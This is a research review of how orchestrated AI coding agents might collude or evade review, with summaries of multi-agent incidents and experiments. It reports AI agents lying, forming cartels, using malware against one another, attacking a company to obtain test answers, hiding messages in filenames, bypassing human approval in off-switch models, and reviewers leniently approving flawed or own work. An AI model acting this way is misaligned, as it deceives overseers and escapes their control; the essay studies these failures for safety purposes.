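Yudkowsky's and Drexler's positions conflict less than they appear to. Yudkowsky says in the opening of *AGI Ruin* that he does not claim any of the difficulties is impossible to solve, only that people are not on course to solve them in time. Drexler says that workable designs exist. They could both be right if developers build other designs instead.

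### Drexler's conditions under an orchestrator

In Drexler's later essay, competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised agents carry out the work, and separate systems monitor it and report to people. Developers are building systems that combine some of these roles. A coding orchestrator usually makes the plans, chooses among them and reads the reports.

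The first condition to weaken is the number of agents. If a developer reads only the orchestrator's summary, the orchestrator alone can mislead them, however many agents the workflow starts. The other agents make a difference only if someone besides the orchestrator hears from them.

The same is true of the lone defector. In the earlier example, five reviewers each had a 20% chance of approving a flawed change, and an orchestrator that needed only one approval got it 67% of the time. If the reviewers are just as accurate but any objection goes straight to the developer, the flawed change gets through only when all five approve it, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

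Subagents usually run on the orchestrator's model, so they are similar by default, but different roles might still divide them. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents shared a codebase but had orders to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some used malware. Running on the same model was evidently not enough to make them cooperate. However, an orchestrator that writes all of its subagents' prompts decides whether their instructions conflict.

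Giving agents opposed tasks may produce the collusion it was supposed to prevent. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also reports that Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete to make money. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and training to withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of a later model's training.

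A shared score removes even that opposition. Suppose a developer trains the author, reviewer and orchestrator together, giving the team 1 if the finished job passes and 0 if it fails. The scorer catches a certain fault with probability *s*, and the delay from fixing it lowers the team's score by *c*. The team scores 1 − *s* on average if the reviewer approves the faulty work and 1 − *c* if the reviewer objects, so objecting raises the score only if *s* is greater than *c*. In the password job, no test covers the mobile app, so *s* is close to zero and the reviewer gets a higher score by not objecting. If the scorer caught nearly every fault, a shared score would encourage honest review.

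According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. He expects that trying to fix this by scoring each agent on its own contribution could lead agents to claim false credit and to obscure their work so that others cannot take credit for it.

Drexler's limits on communication hold up better. Subagents usually report to the orchestrator rather than to one another, but the orchestrator can pass messages between them or give them all the same briefing. Agents with access to the same files can also leave notes for one another, and in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents used filenames to exchange hidden messages.

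Most subagents also start with almost no context and finish with one report, which is close to the single decision Drexler wants. But the orchestrator keeps context from the whole job, and a memory directory can carry information over to the next job.

Subagents may not know that other agents exist, so common knowledge is easy to limit. But copies of a model can coordinate more easily than unrelated systems, because each copy's own inclinations are good evidence of what another copy will do. Drexler proposes giving systems different information in training, but copies have all had the same training. Anderson expects future training data to include accounts of the July incident, from which later models could learn how the agents organised themselves.

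### Failing together without a shared goal

Drexler and Yudkowsky both have in mind agents that cooperate to get something they want. Such agents might share a lasting goal, which they would pursue from job to job and hide when watched. But agents can also misbehave together because they are in the same situation, then behave well the next day.

Suppose the online shop's code includes a test that no honest change can pass. Any copy of the model that gets stuck on it might look for a way to cheat, though it would work honestly elsewhere. If each copy cheats without relying on the others, this is a correlated failure, not collusion. It becomes collusion if the copies start to rely on one another, for instance by sharing a trick for getting past the test.

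Anderson argues that people underrate this kind of failure. His main evidence is the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test. The agents pursued only that narrow aim and were still dangerous. He expects such failures to be highly correlated across copies and describes two ways they could happen. A bad idea can spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website, can trigger the failure in many agents at once.

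A safety argument based on evidence that current models have no stable hidden goals would cover neither. Anderson therefore wants monitors to be different models from the agents they watch, preferably from different families.

Copies of one AI system can all fail on the same job without coordinating. Suppose five copies, including the reviewer, each fail on 1% of jobs. If the same feature of a job makes every copy fail, all five will fail together on 1% of jobs, which would almost never happen if their failures were independent. A developer who tests the agents one at a time would measure a 1% failure rate in both cases. Most of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion don't help here, because the copies can fail together without messages, memory or trust, but using different systems does.

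The evidence that such failures are strongly correlated is weaker. Anderson himself says that agents probably would not have found the July message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the ones that joined in may have needed little persuading. A good test would compare agents that saw the messages with agents that were stuck on the same task but did not see them. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to mitigate for now, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

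Authors and reviewers are also usually in somewhat different situations. The author may have spent an hour failing the impossible test, while the reviewer sees only the finished change and has different instructions. This separation protects the review unless the orchestrator removes it, for example by presenting the author's excuse as fact in the reviewer's task message.

Situational failures should also be easier to study, since a developer who knows the situation can replay it and watch the agents fail again. An agent with a lasting hidden goal, by contrast, might suspect a test and behave well. Anderson accepts that correlated failures are less dangerous than coordinated agents with hidden goals. He finds Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, although he thinks it underestimates very widespread failures. His argument about what single-agent tests miss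 is convincing, but he has not yet shown how often copies fail together.

He also suggests that situational failures could become more lasting. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others, and groups may become more ambitious than their members were at first. The July agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, but the group never adopted a more ambitious goal, and Anderson calls the evidence mixed.

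### A group that resists correction

A group of AI agents can also escape human control even if each member would accept that control when working alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this in a simple model. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it is at least as willing to wait for a person's approval as to act without approval or switch itself off.

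The model builds on an earlier one in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). In that earlier model, an agent is unsure whether an action would help or harm a person. If it waits, the person can approve the action or switch the agent off. An agent that believes the person always chooses correctly will wait, because waiting has no downside and may prevent a mistake.

People make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough will prefer to act. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and let *β* measure how error-prone the person is. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent is corrigible exactly when

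|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

Greater uncertainty makes the agent more willing to wait, and a less reliable person makes it less willing.

In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign and can launch it, ask the marketing manager, or scrap it. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if run alone and the other's to be worth −0.48. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent would ask the manager if the other had scrapped its campaign. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, 40% to the first and 60% to the second. Each cell gives the first agent's expected result, then the second's:

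| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents ask the manager, the expected results are 0.39 for agent 1 and 0.40 for agent 2. But agent 1 can get 0.41 by launching without asking. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, which gives it 0.10 instead of 0.03. Agent 1 has no reason to go back to asking, since that would lower its result from −0.10 to −0.18. Both end up bypassing the manager, with lower expected results than if they had both asked. The risk to each agent is that the manager will run only the other's campaign.

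Sharing a budget also makes the agents more confident. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1's launch changes the result by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.384, and the limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

The problem disappears if the combined value of the actions is the sum of their separate values, as it might be for two campaigns with separate budgets and customers. Any number of agents that are corrigible alone are then corrigible together. A small departure from this sum can break the result. If an agent values its own action at 0.4 and expects a bonus of 0.15 when both agents act, the total of 0.55 is over the limit. Agrawal and colleagues report failures under many other ways of combining values, but leave the supporting plots to an extended version. Changes to one codebase often affect each other, so adding their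 separate values will often be wrong.

The agents in this example don't collude. They distrust each other's campaigns, and a developer who tested each agent alone would have found nothing wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) aims for a guarantee that also covers agents created by other agents, which would be useful for subagents. The campaign example shows that such a guarantee also has to cover how those agents respond to one another.

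The model leaves out much of how orchestrators work. Its agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and none of them directs the others. They can also override the manager, whereas a Claude Code subagent that prefers to act must still get past a permission system it does not control. The manager knows what each campaign is worth, while most developers know less than that about a large code change. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people lack information, even a single agent helping a perfectly rational person may sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. An earlier paper on several agents, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), covers only two special cases.

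The definition of a corrigible group is also strict, because a single bad stable outcome disqualifies the group even if a better one exists. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries' AI systems facing a cyber threat. If both wait for approval, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without it, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both acting is a stable outcome even though both would do better by waiting. If an orchestrator ran both systems, what it told each about the other could determine whether either waited for approval.

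## Experiments on what an orchestrator can do to its subagents and reviewers

If an orchestrator's account of a situation can determine whether its agents wait for approval, it matters how readily real models go along with it. Researchers have begun to measure this, and also the effects of letting an orchestrator choose its agents and of influences on those agents before the job starts. Most of these experiments had other purposes, so they give only indirect evidence about reviewers.

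### What gets lost between the brief and the subagent

The obvious test is to show a reviewer a flawed change twice, once with the full brief and once after an orchestrator has cut the relevant fact from it, and compare the verdicts. Nobody appears to have published this test. The closest experiment is in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

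Ten of their twelve tasks are requests to a consultancy, each modelled on a US federal enforcement case. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities, who refinance and pay late fees. The consultancy's agents have job titles and email one another, and one writes the final proposal. The other two go to a software team, which looks more like Claude Code. A project manager splits the brief into tickets, and the coding agents approve one another's work.

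With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. To score ethics for the consultancy, other AI models judged how well each proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, partly because they refused more of the requests. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Crowdworkers who did not know which system had written a proposal also preferred the single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only one crowdworker rated each proposal.

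A team of agents can go wrong without any of them hiding anything, as one run of a software task shows. The task was to write a program that picks 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, with less than 5% misinformation. A single agent working alone wrote a program that penalised articles that looked false, and 20% of its picks were misinformation. In the team, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, although it had loosened the limit to 20%. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Neither agent had seen the other's work, and 88% of the team's picks were misinformation.

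Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the work was divided. Constraints that the manager left out of a ticket tended to disappear. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections contributed without considering them.

The reviewers were little help, since they tended to run the existing tests and approve. In another run of the news task, an agent wrote a script that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced ranking itself but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. This looks more like deference or leniency than collusion, because nothing suggests that either agent was counting on the other.

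Dividing the work may not explain the whole gap, because the teams also tried a wider range of solutions. In the other software task, a program decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Single agents mostly settled on one simple method, while the teams tried more methods and found cheaper policies that missed more cases. A thorough search for savings could find such policies even if every agent had read the full brief. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

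The result also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores (now on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, because its single agents scored badly too. All the models date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller by now, at least for Claude.

Shen and colleagues also explicitly told agents to ignore ethics, which is their closest test of an orchestrator that writes bad instructions. In the sepsis task, single agents still refused to discharge patients when doing so would endanger the patients' lives, while teams were more willing to put cost first. In 90 randomly assembled consultancies, adding even a few agents with these instructions made the proposals less ethical without a matching gain for the business. But the researchers wrote the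 instructions, so these results do not show that an orchestrator would write them.

### Hidden orchestrators and visible leaders

Subagents often know little about who is directing them. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether that matters in 365 runs with teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some teams had an agent that led openly, some had one that coordinated in secret, and the rest had no leader. The secret coordinator's edits reached the workers as "Team policy has been updated". Half of the test conditions added long ethical instructions to every agent's prompt.

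In 180 runs, the teams discussed a dilemma in which an automated housing facility makes increasingly abusive demands and finally tells them to expel someone into the freezing cold. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of those runs.

Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration causes "dissociation", both in the orchestrator and in the workers. His index for the dilemma runs is

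*D* = *z*(private share) + *z*(protective words) − *z*(sexual words),

where the private share is the proportion of an agent's actions that are private notes instead of messages, and *z* measures how far a value lies from the average in standard deviations. Among teams with the ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.98 standard deviations higher than those with a visible leader, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.55.

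The difference is sizeable, but it probably doesn't measure dissociation. Private notes must account for all of it, because teams with hidden orchestrators used the fewest protective words, which lowers their score, and the difference grows to 1.31 when Fukui leaves out the sexual words. The hidden orchestrator's prompt includes the sentence "Your statements are not directly visible to members," and an agent that believes nobody can hear it has a good reason to write notes. Private notes made up 44% of the hidden orchestrator's actions and 11% of its workers' actions. For visible leaders and their workers, the figures were 22% and 5%, so both kinds of leader wrote notes about four times as often as their workers.

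The workers' behaviour is harder to explain away, because their prompts did not mention an orchestrator. They still wrote private notes about twice as often as workers under a visible leader, so something about the hidden arrangement evidently changed how they behaved. If all five agents acted equally often, the workers account for about half of the team's increase. But writing more notes is not a sign of worse judgement, and an agent might even use notes to think before it speaks.

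The index also counts protective words as a sign of dissociation, while the paper's title treats a lack of them as the harm. Fukui says nobody has systematically checked whether the keyword lists measure what he intends, and he calls this the study's most significant limitation of that kind.

In the software review, which is more relevant to oversight, the hidden orchestrator made no measurable difference. By Fukui's count, every team found at least one planted error. He takes this as a warning that good output can conceal internal distortion, but a simpler reading is that hidden orchestration did not harm the review. The keyword scoring was lenient, since it also registered a hit in all 60 runs with a clean specification. Still, words related to the planted security flaw came up 10.6 times per run when the flaw was present and 2.9 times when it was not, so the teams probably noticed it.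 The errors seem to have been easy for this model to find, and the orchestrator had no reason to steer anyone away from them.

### Whom the orchestrator trusts

An agent that objects can lose its influence without anyone overruling it. In the consultancies Shen and colleagues studied, some agents raised ethical concerns or refused to take part. The others stopped emailing them and carried on among themselves, so the agent writing the final proposal heard mostly from agents that had not objected.

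*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) directly studied how orchestrators choose which subagents to rely on. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator works with four subagents. One subagent has a dangerous private instruction, such as to ignore risks or follow an attacker's plan, and the other three are on the user's side. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so it has to decide which subagents will do the work, which will check it, and whose advice to follow. The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators, some with more than one harness (the software that connects an orchestrator to its subagents). This gave 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

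The orchestrator sees a roster that describes each subagent, and the researchers could make the descriptions false. In one version, the roster presents subagents from the orchestrator's own model family as outsiders, and outsiders as family. These are the results for the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness:

| Share of tasks in which | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
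| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky subagent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response governed what was carried out | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Mao and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the share nearly triples, and attribute the change to the label. But in their worked examples, the models serving as subagents change along with the label. Only the orchestrator sees the labels, so they should not make a subagent's own answers more dangerous. Yet risky responses became far more common, while the risky subagent received work only 15 percentage points more often. The different mix of models could explain part of this increase, and perhaps some of the smaller ones.

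When the subagents came from several families, the orchestrators also gave the one from their own true family about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would. This could be a problem for review, because corrections worked better when they came from a different family. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from its own family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family.

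Earlier corrections also worked better. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action, and in 56.5% when it arrived afterwards. Even an accurate review may be too late if it starts after the agents have changed the files.

When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases. This is alarming, but such cases seem uncommon. Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after being contradicted. More often, no contradiction reached the orchestrator. Even when it had to consult all four subagents, about half of the tasks produced no evidence against any response.

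Mao and colleagues also tried hiding the labels, with one model as orchestrator. This improved 20 of 24 results across three harnesses, although final harm rose slightly in two of the harnesses. Certifying the labels as genuine raised final harm in all three, probably because it gave the orchestrator more reason to rely on the labels.

In all these tasks, the danger comes from a subagent, and the orchestrator fails by trusting it. The experiment shows that orchestrators can be bad at judging which agents to trust. It does not show an orchestrator picking the reviewer most likely to approve its work, and there seems to be no published experiment that does.

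### The arithmetic of choosing among reviewers

An orchestrator that keeps asking until one reviewer approves does not need to know which reviewers are lenient. In the earlier example, each reviewer independently missed the flaw 20% of the time. The chance that the flawed change passes depends on how many reviewers there are and how many of them have to approve:

| Reviewers | One approval is enough | A majority must approve | All must approve |
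|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |

Whoever sets the rule therefore has more influence than any of the reviewers. But requiring every reviewer to approve also blocks many good changes. If each of the five wrongly rejects a good change 10% of the time, all five will approve it only 59% of the time. A majority rule passes 99% of good changes and still stops 94% of the flawed ones.

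An approval is also much weaker evidence that a change is sound if it follows several rejections. Suppose 10% of changes are flawed. If the first reviewer approves a change, the chance that it is flawed drops to 2.4%. If four reviewers reject it and the fifth approves, the chance is 99%, because a good change almost never gets four rejections. If an orchestrator tries up to five reviewers and reports only the approval, readers of its report cannot tell these cases apart. Of the changes it reports as approved, 7% are flawed, which is not much lower than the 10% before review.

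An orchestrator can do this without bad intent. If it is told to get the change through review, it might treat a rejection as a failed step and try again, as programmers do with a test that fails now and then. Trying again is good practice if the orchestrator fixes the problem first, but the figures above apply if it only starts a new reviewer.

Correlated errors would pull every figure in the table back towards 20%. A careless orchestrator would then gain less by asking again, but a strict developer would also gain less by requiring five approvals.

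### Passing on traits through unrelated data

When a developer trains reviewers on an orchestrator's output, reading the training data might not reveal which habits come with it.

Cloud and colleagues described such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They tell a "teacher" model in its prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

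The teacher and student need to have the same base model, or at least very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between different base models. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let the student start with parameters *θ*, and let the teacher have the slightly different parameters *θ* + *Δ*, where *Δ* is the change that gave it the trait. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *JΔ*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. If training minimises squared error, one small step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by

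*ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*,

where *η* is the size of the step. The product of this change with *Δ* is *η*‖*JΔ*‖², which is never negative. So the student moves in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever the data is about. A model from another family has a different *J*, and there is no reason why the same numbers should push it towards cats.

The calculation only loosely explains the cat experiment, because the teacher there had a different prompt but the same parameters. But it shows why a reviewer that shares the orchestrator's base model is more exposed than one from another model family.

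Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a way of training a model that uses fewer resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of this addition. When they trained a small Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. They also found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

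The student's context also has to match the one used in training. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt and in 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen.

This is only partly reassuring. A developer could easily use the same standing instructions to train a product's reviewer and to run it, which would meet this condition. Nief and colleagues also did not test OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. On the other hand, a fondness for wolves is very different from a habit of approving one author's work. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a reviewer on an orchestrator's unrelated output and then measured the reviewer's leniency.

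### Spread from agent to agent

An orchestrator cannot retrain other agents in the middle of a job, but it can give them text to read. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) show in *Thought Virus* that hidden influence can also spread this way. They biased one agent towards a concept by adding text to its prompt that was unrelated in meaning to that concept. The bias weakened as it spread through networks of six agents in two different layouts, but it did not disappear. Anderson considers this kind of spread much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion.

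Open persuasion is easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and prompted one of them to spread an ideology, which it could do only by sending messages. They counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly promoted the ideology at the end. A call for AI systems to dominate people spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless enthusiasm for whales spread more widely, including among agents running on Haiku.

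A short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. The ideologies also spread poorly when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary. But an orchestrator can usually message every subagent directly, and it writes the task messages in which such a warning might appear. The ideologies also lasted by getting into memory files, and a Claude Code reviewer that keeps a memory directory has the same weakness.

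Briefly biasing one reviewer may be enough to bias a whole panel. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in a simulated hiring panel, an ethnic bias placed in one agent for two rounds spread to the entire panel and remained after the researchers removed it from that agent's prompt. If review panels behave the same way, replacing the first biased reviewer would not remove the bias, and the developer would have to replace the whole panel with reviewers that had not read the earlier discussion.

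### Orchestrators without an aim of their own

Almost none of the orchestrators in these experiments had goals of their own. Shen and colleagues' managers worked towards a client's goals, Fukui's hidden coordinators followed a script, and Mao and colleagues set out to mislead the orchestrator. In the studies of spread, the source was an ordinary group member whose prompt the researchers had written.

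An orchestrator trying to get a flawed change approved could choose wording and reviewers that make approval more likely, so its influence might be much greater than these results suggest. The attempt might also fail because its subagents recognise it and object, or the orchestrator's training might keep it from trying at all.

A fairer test would give the orchestrator a change with a known flaw and a reason to get it approved, such as a deadline, and then let it write the briefs and decide how many reviewers to start. For comparison, a separate program would assign reviewers at random, much as Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat, and give them the developer's original request. The difference in how often the flaw got through would measure how much controlling the review helps the orchestrator get a flawed change approved.

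## Experiments on AI models reviewing their own work and work like it

A review can fail even if the orchestrator doesn't try to influence it. An orchestrator that reviews the work itself, or a reviewer running on the same model, may judge the work too leniently or share the author's mistakes. Researchers have measured these two problems far more thoroughly than collusion.

### The same patch in a new conversation

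The easiest way to review a coding model's finished patch (a proposed change to a program) is to ask the model, in the same conversation, whether the patch is correct. This can also be cheaper, because the system can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same answer in that conversation as in a new one.

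The researchers presented work in three ways. In the baseline, a user pastes a patch into a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the "previous turn" version, the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for the rating. In the "same turn" version, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response. The patch is the same in all three versions, so its quality and style cannot explain a change in the rating. If the model rates the patch more favourably when it is presented as the model's own, the researchers call the difference self-attribution bias.

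They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5, on several kinds of work:

- For correctness, models fixed problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests, and rated their own patches. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that mistakes would be common.
- For security, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that told the model to do something unsafe. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked for a risk rating and whether to approve the patch.
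- For computer use, models rated the risk of actions in 200 written scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In a separate simulation, an AI office assistant under threat of replacement could leak confidential documents by email.
- Essays, short stories and multiple-choice questions served as simpler comparisons.

On the SWE-bench patches, the researchers could compare the ratings with the test results. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

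When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. At these scores, if GPT-5 were given 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, it would rank about 1 pair wrongly in a new conversation, 8 when the patches were in its previous turn, and 11 when it wrote and rated them in the same turn.

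The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones. Adding two points to every rating would have kept the patches in the same order and left the AUROC unchanged.

In one of the security settings, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when the conversation presented it as their own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. It was 5 to 10 times rarer for the model to rate a leak as high risk when it was its own action and low risk in a new conversation. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason made no consistent difference.

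All ten models showed the bias on some tasks but not on all of them. The tasks were short and simple, so the bias could be larger or smaller in a coding session that lasts hours.

Khullar and colleagues call these failures "collusion-like" because the result is the same as if a reviewer had covered for its author. But they think it very unlikely that the models were scheming. Nothing in the experiment required one model to protect another deliberately, so these failures are leniency, as that term was used for the password job.

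### Telling a model that it wrote the work

Hiding the author's identity would probably not solve the problem. Khullar and colleagues pasted unsafe patches into new conversations and attributed them to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A model's average ratings under these labels were typically within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. Models rated a patch as much safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn than under any of the labels.

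*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7. Each selection was labelled, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or "another language model". All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label, by about 0.4 points on average, and who had really made the selection made almost no difference.

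The two results are closer than they appear. A shift of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues treat differences of half a point as minor because the shifts they got by moving the patch were much larger. Chae and colleagues had 4,800 ratings, enough to show that a small shift was not due to chance. Opinions about story ideas may also be easier to sway than judgements about insecure code.

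An orchestrator that writes a reviewer's task message can add either label. This evidence suggests that doing so could tilt the verdict slightly, but that holding the review in the conversation that produced the work would tilt it much more.

### Tests on stored examples

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of good and bad actions produced by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that such tests often miss self-attribution bias. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 when rating GPT-5's patches, even if the conversation presented them as Sonnet's own. A developer relying on that figure would expect a monitor to misrank about 1 in 100 pairs of good and bad patches, but GPT-5 misranked up to 11 in 100 when it had written the patches itself.

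This comparison changes the reviewer as well as the authorship, so Sonnet might just be less biased than GPT-5. A grid in which the models rated their own and one another's patches gives stronger evidence. Ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated a patch it had actually written. Seven of the ten models became harsher on essays they had not written when the conversation presented those essays as theirs.

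In the 200 computer-use scenarios, however, some of the models' ratings shifted even though the models had not chosen any of the actions. A fixed set of examples can therefore reveal some of the bias, but a good result does not rule it out.

### Judging work that the orchestrator commissioned

Khullar and colleagues did not test an orchestrator judging work it had just commissioned. One reason to expect less bias in that case is that the orchestrator has not written the code and receives the subagent's report as text from elsewhere, like a patch that a user pastes into a new conversation.

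On the other hand, the orchestrator's earlier turns contain its plan and its task message, and the finished work mostly follows them. Khullar and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from a model's prior commitment to what it produced. If so, the bias may extend to work that carries out the model's plan. In the password job, Claude's own message left out the mobile app, so Claude could be slow to notice that the subagent left it out too.

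A developer could test whether the running conversation affects the orchestrator's judgment by having it judge the same report twice, once in that conversation and once in a new one that contains only the original request and the report. The reports would have to come from real jobs that the orchestrator had just commissioned, since using stored reports might hide the effect. Deleting the subagent's name from the report would probably make little difference.

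The study applies more directly to a Claude Code fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. If Claude writes a patch and a fork reviews it, the patch is in the fork's own earlier turns, as in the study's previous-turn condition. An ordinary subagent starts without those turns, which supports Anthropic's advice to use one as a reviewer.

There is less evidence that a fresh start helps a reviewer find particular faults. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work, according to Song's logs. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error. The same model scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be chance.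 In an earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), subagents that received the original request along with the work scored 23.8%. That was lower than the fresh session's score, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

These scores come from poor records. The session that ran the same-model reviews also wrote up their findings and did not keep the raw output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The tasks also differ. Song's reviewers had to list specific faults, which may leave less room for leniency than giving an overall verdict, as the reviewers of Khullar and colleagues did.

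### Models that prefer their own answers

Self-attribution bias concerns how a model treats the same piece of work in different settings. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own work when choosing between several pieces, even when it isn't told who wrote them. Researchers usually call the model making the choice a judge.

Much of the current research builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). In that study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then compared their own summaries with those by people and by the other two models. Each model tended to favour its own. When shown two summaries, GPT-4 also correctly identified the one it had written 73.5% of the time.

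Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 examples, both models did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging a text's length, followed the same trend. The researchers take this as evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes the preference. The models were also unreliable judges, since swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

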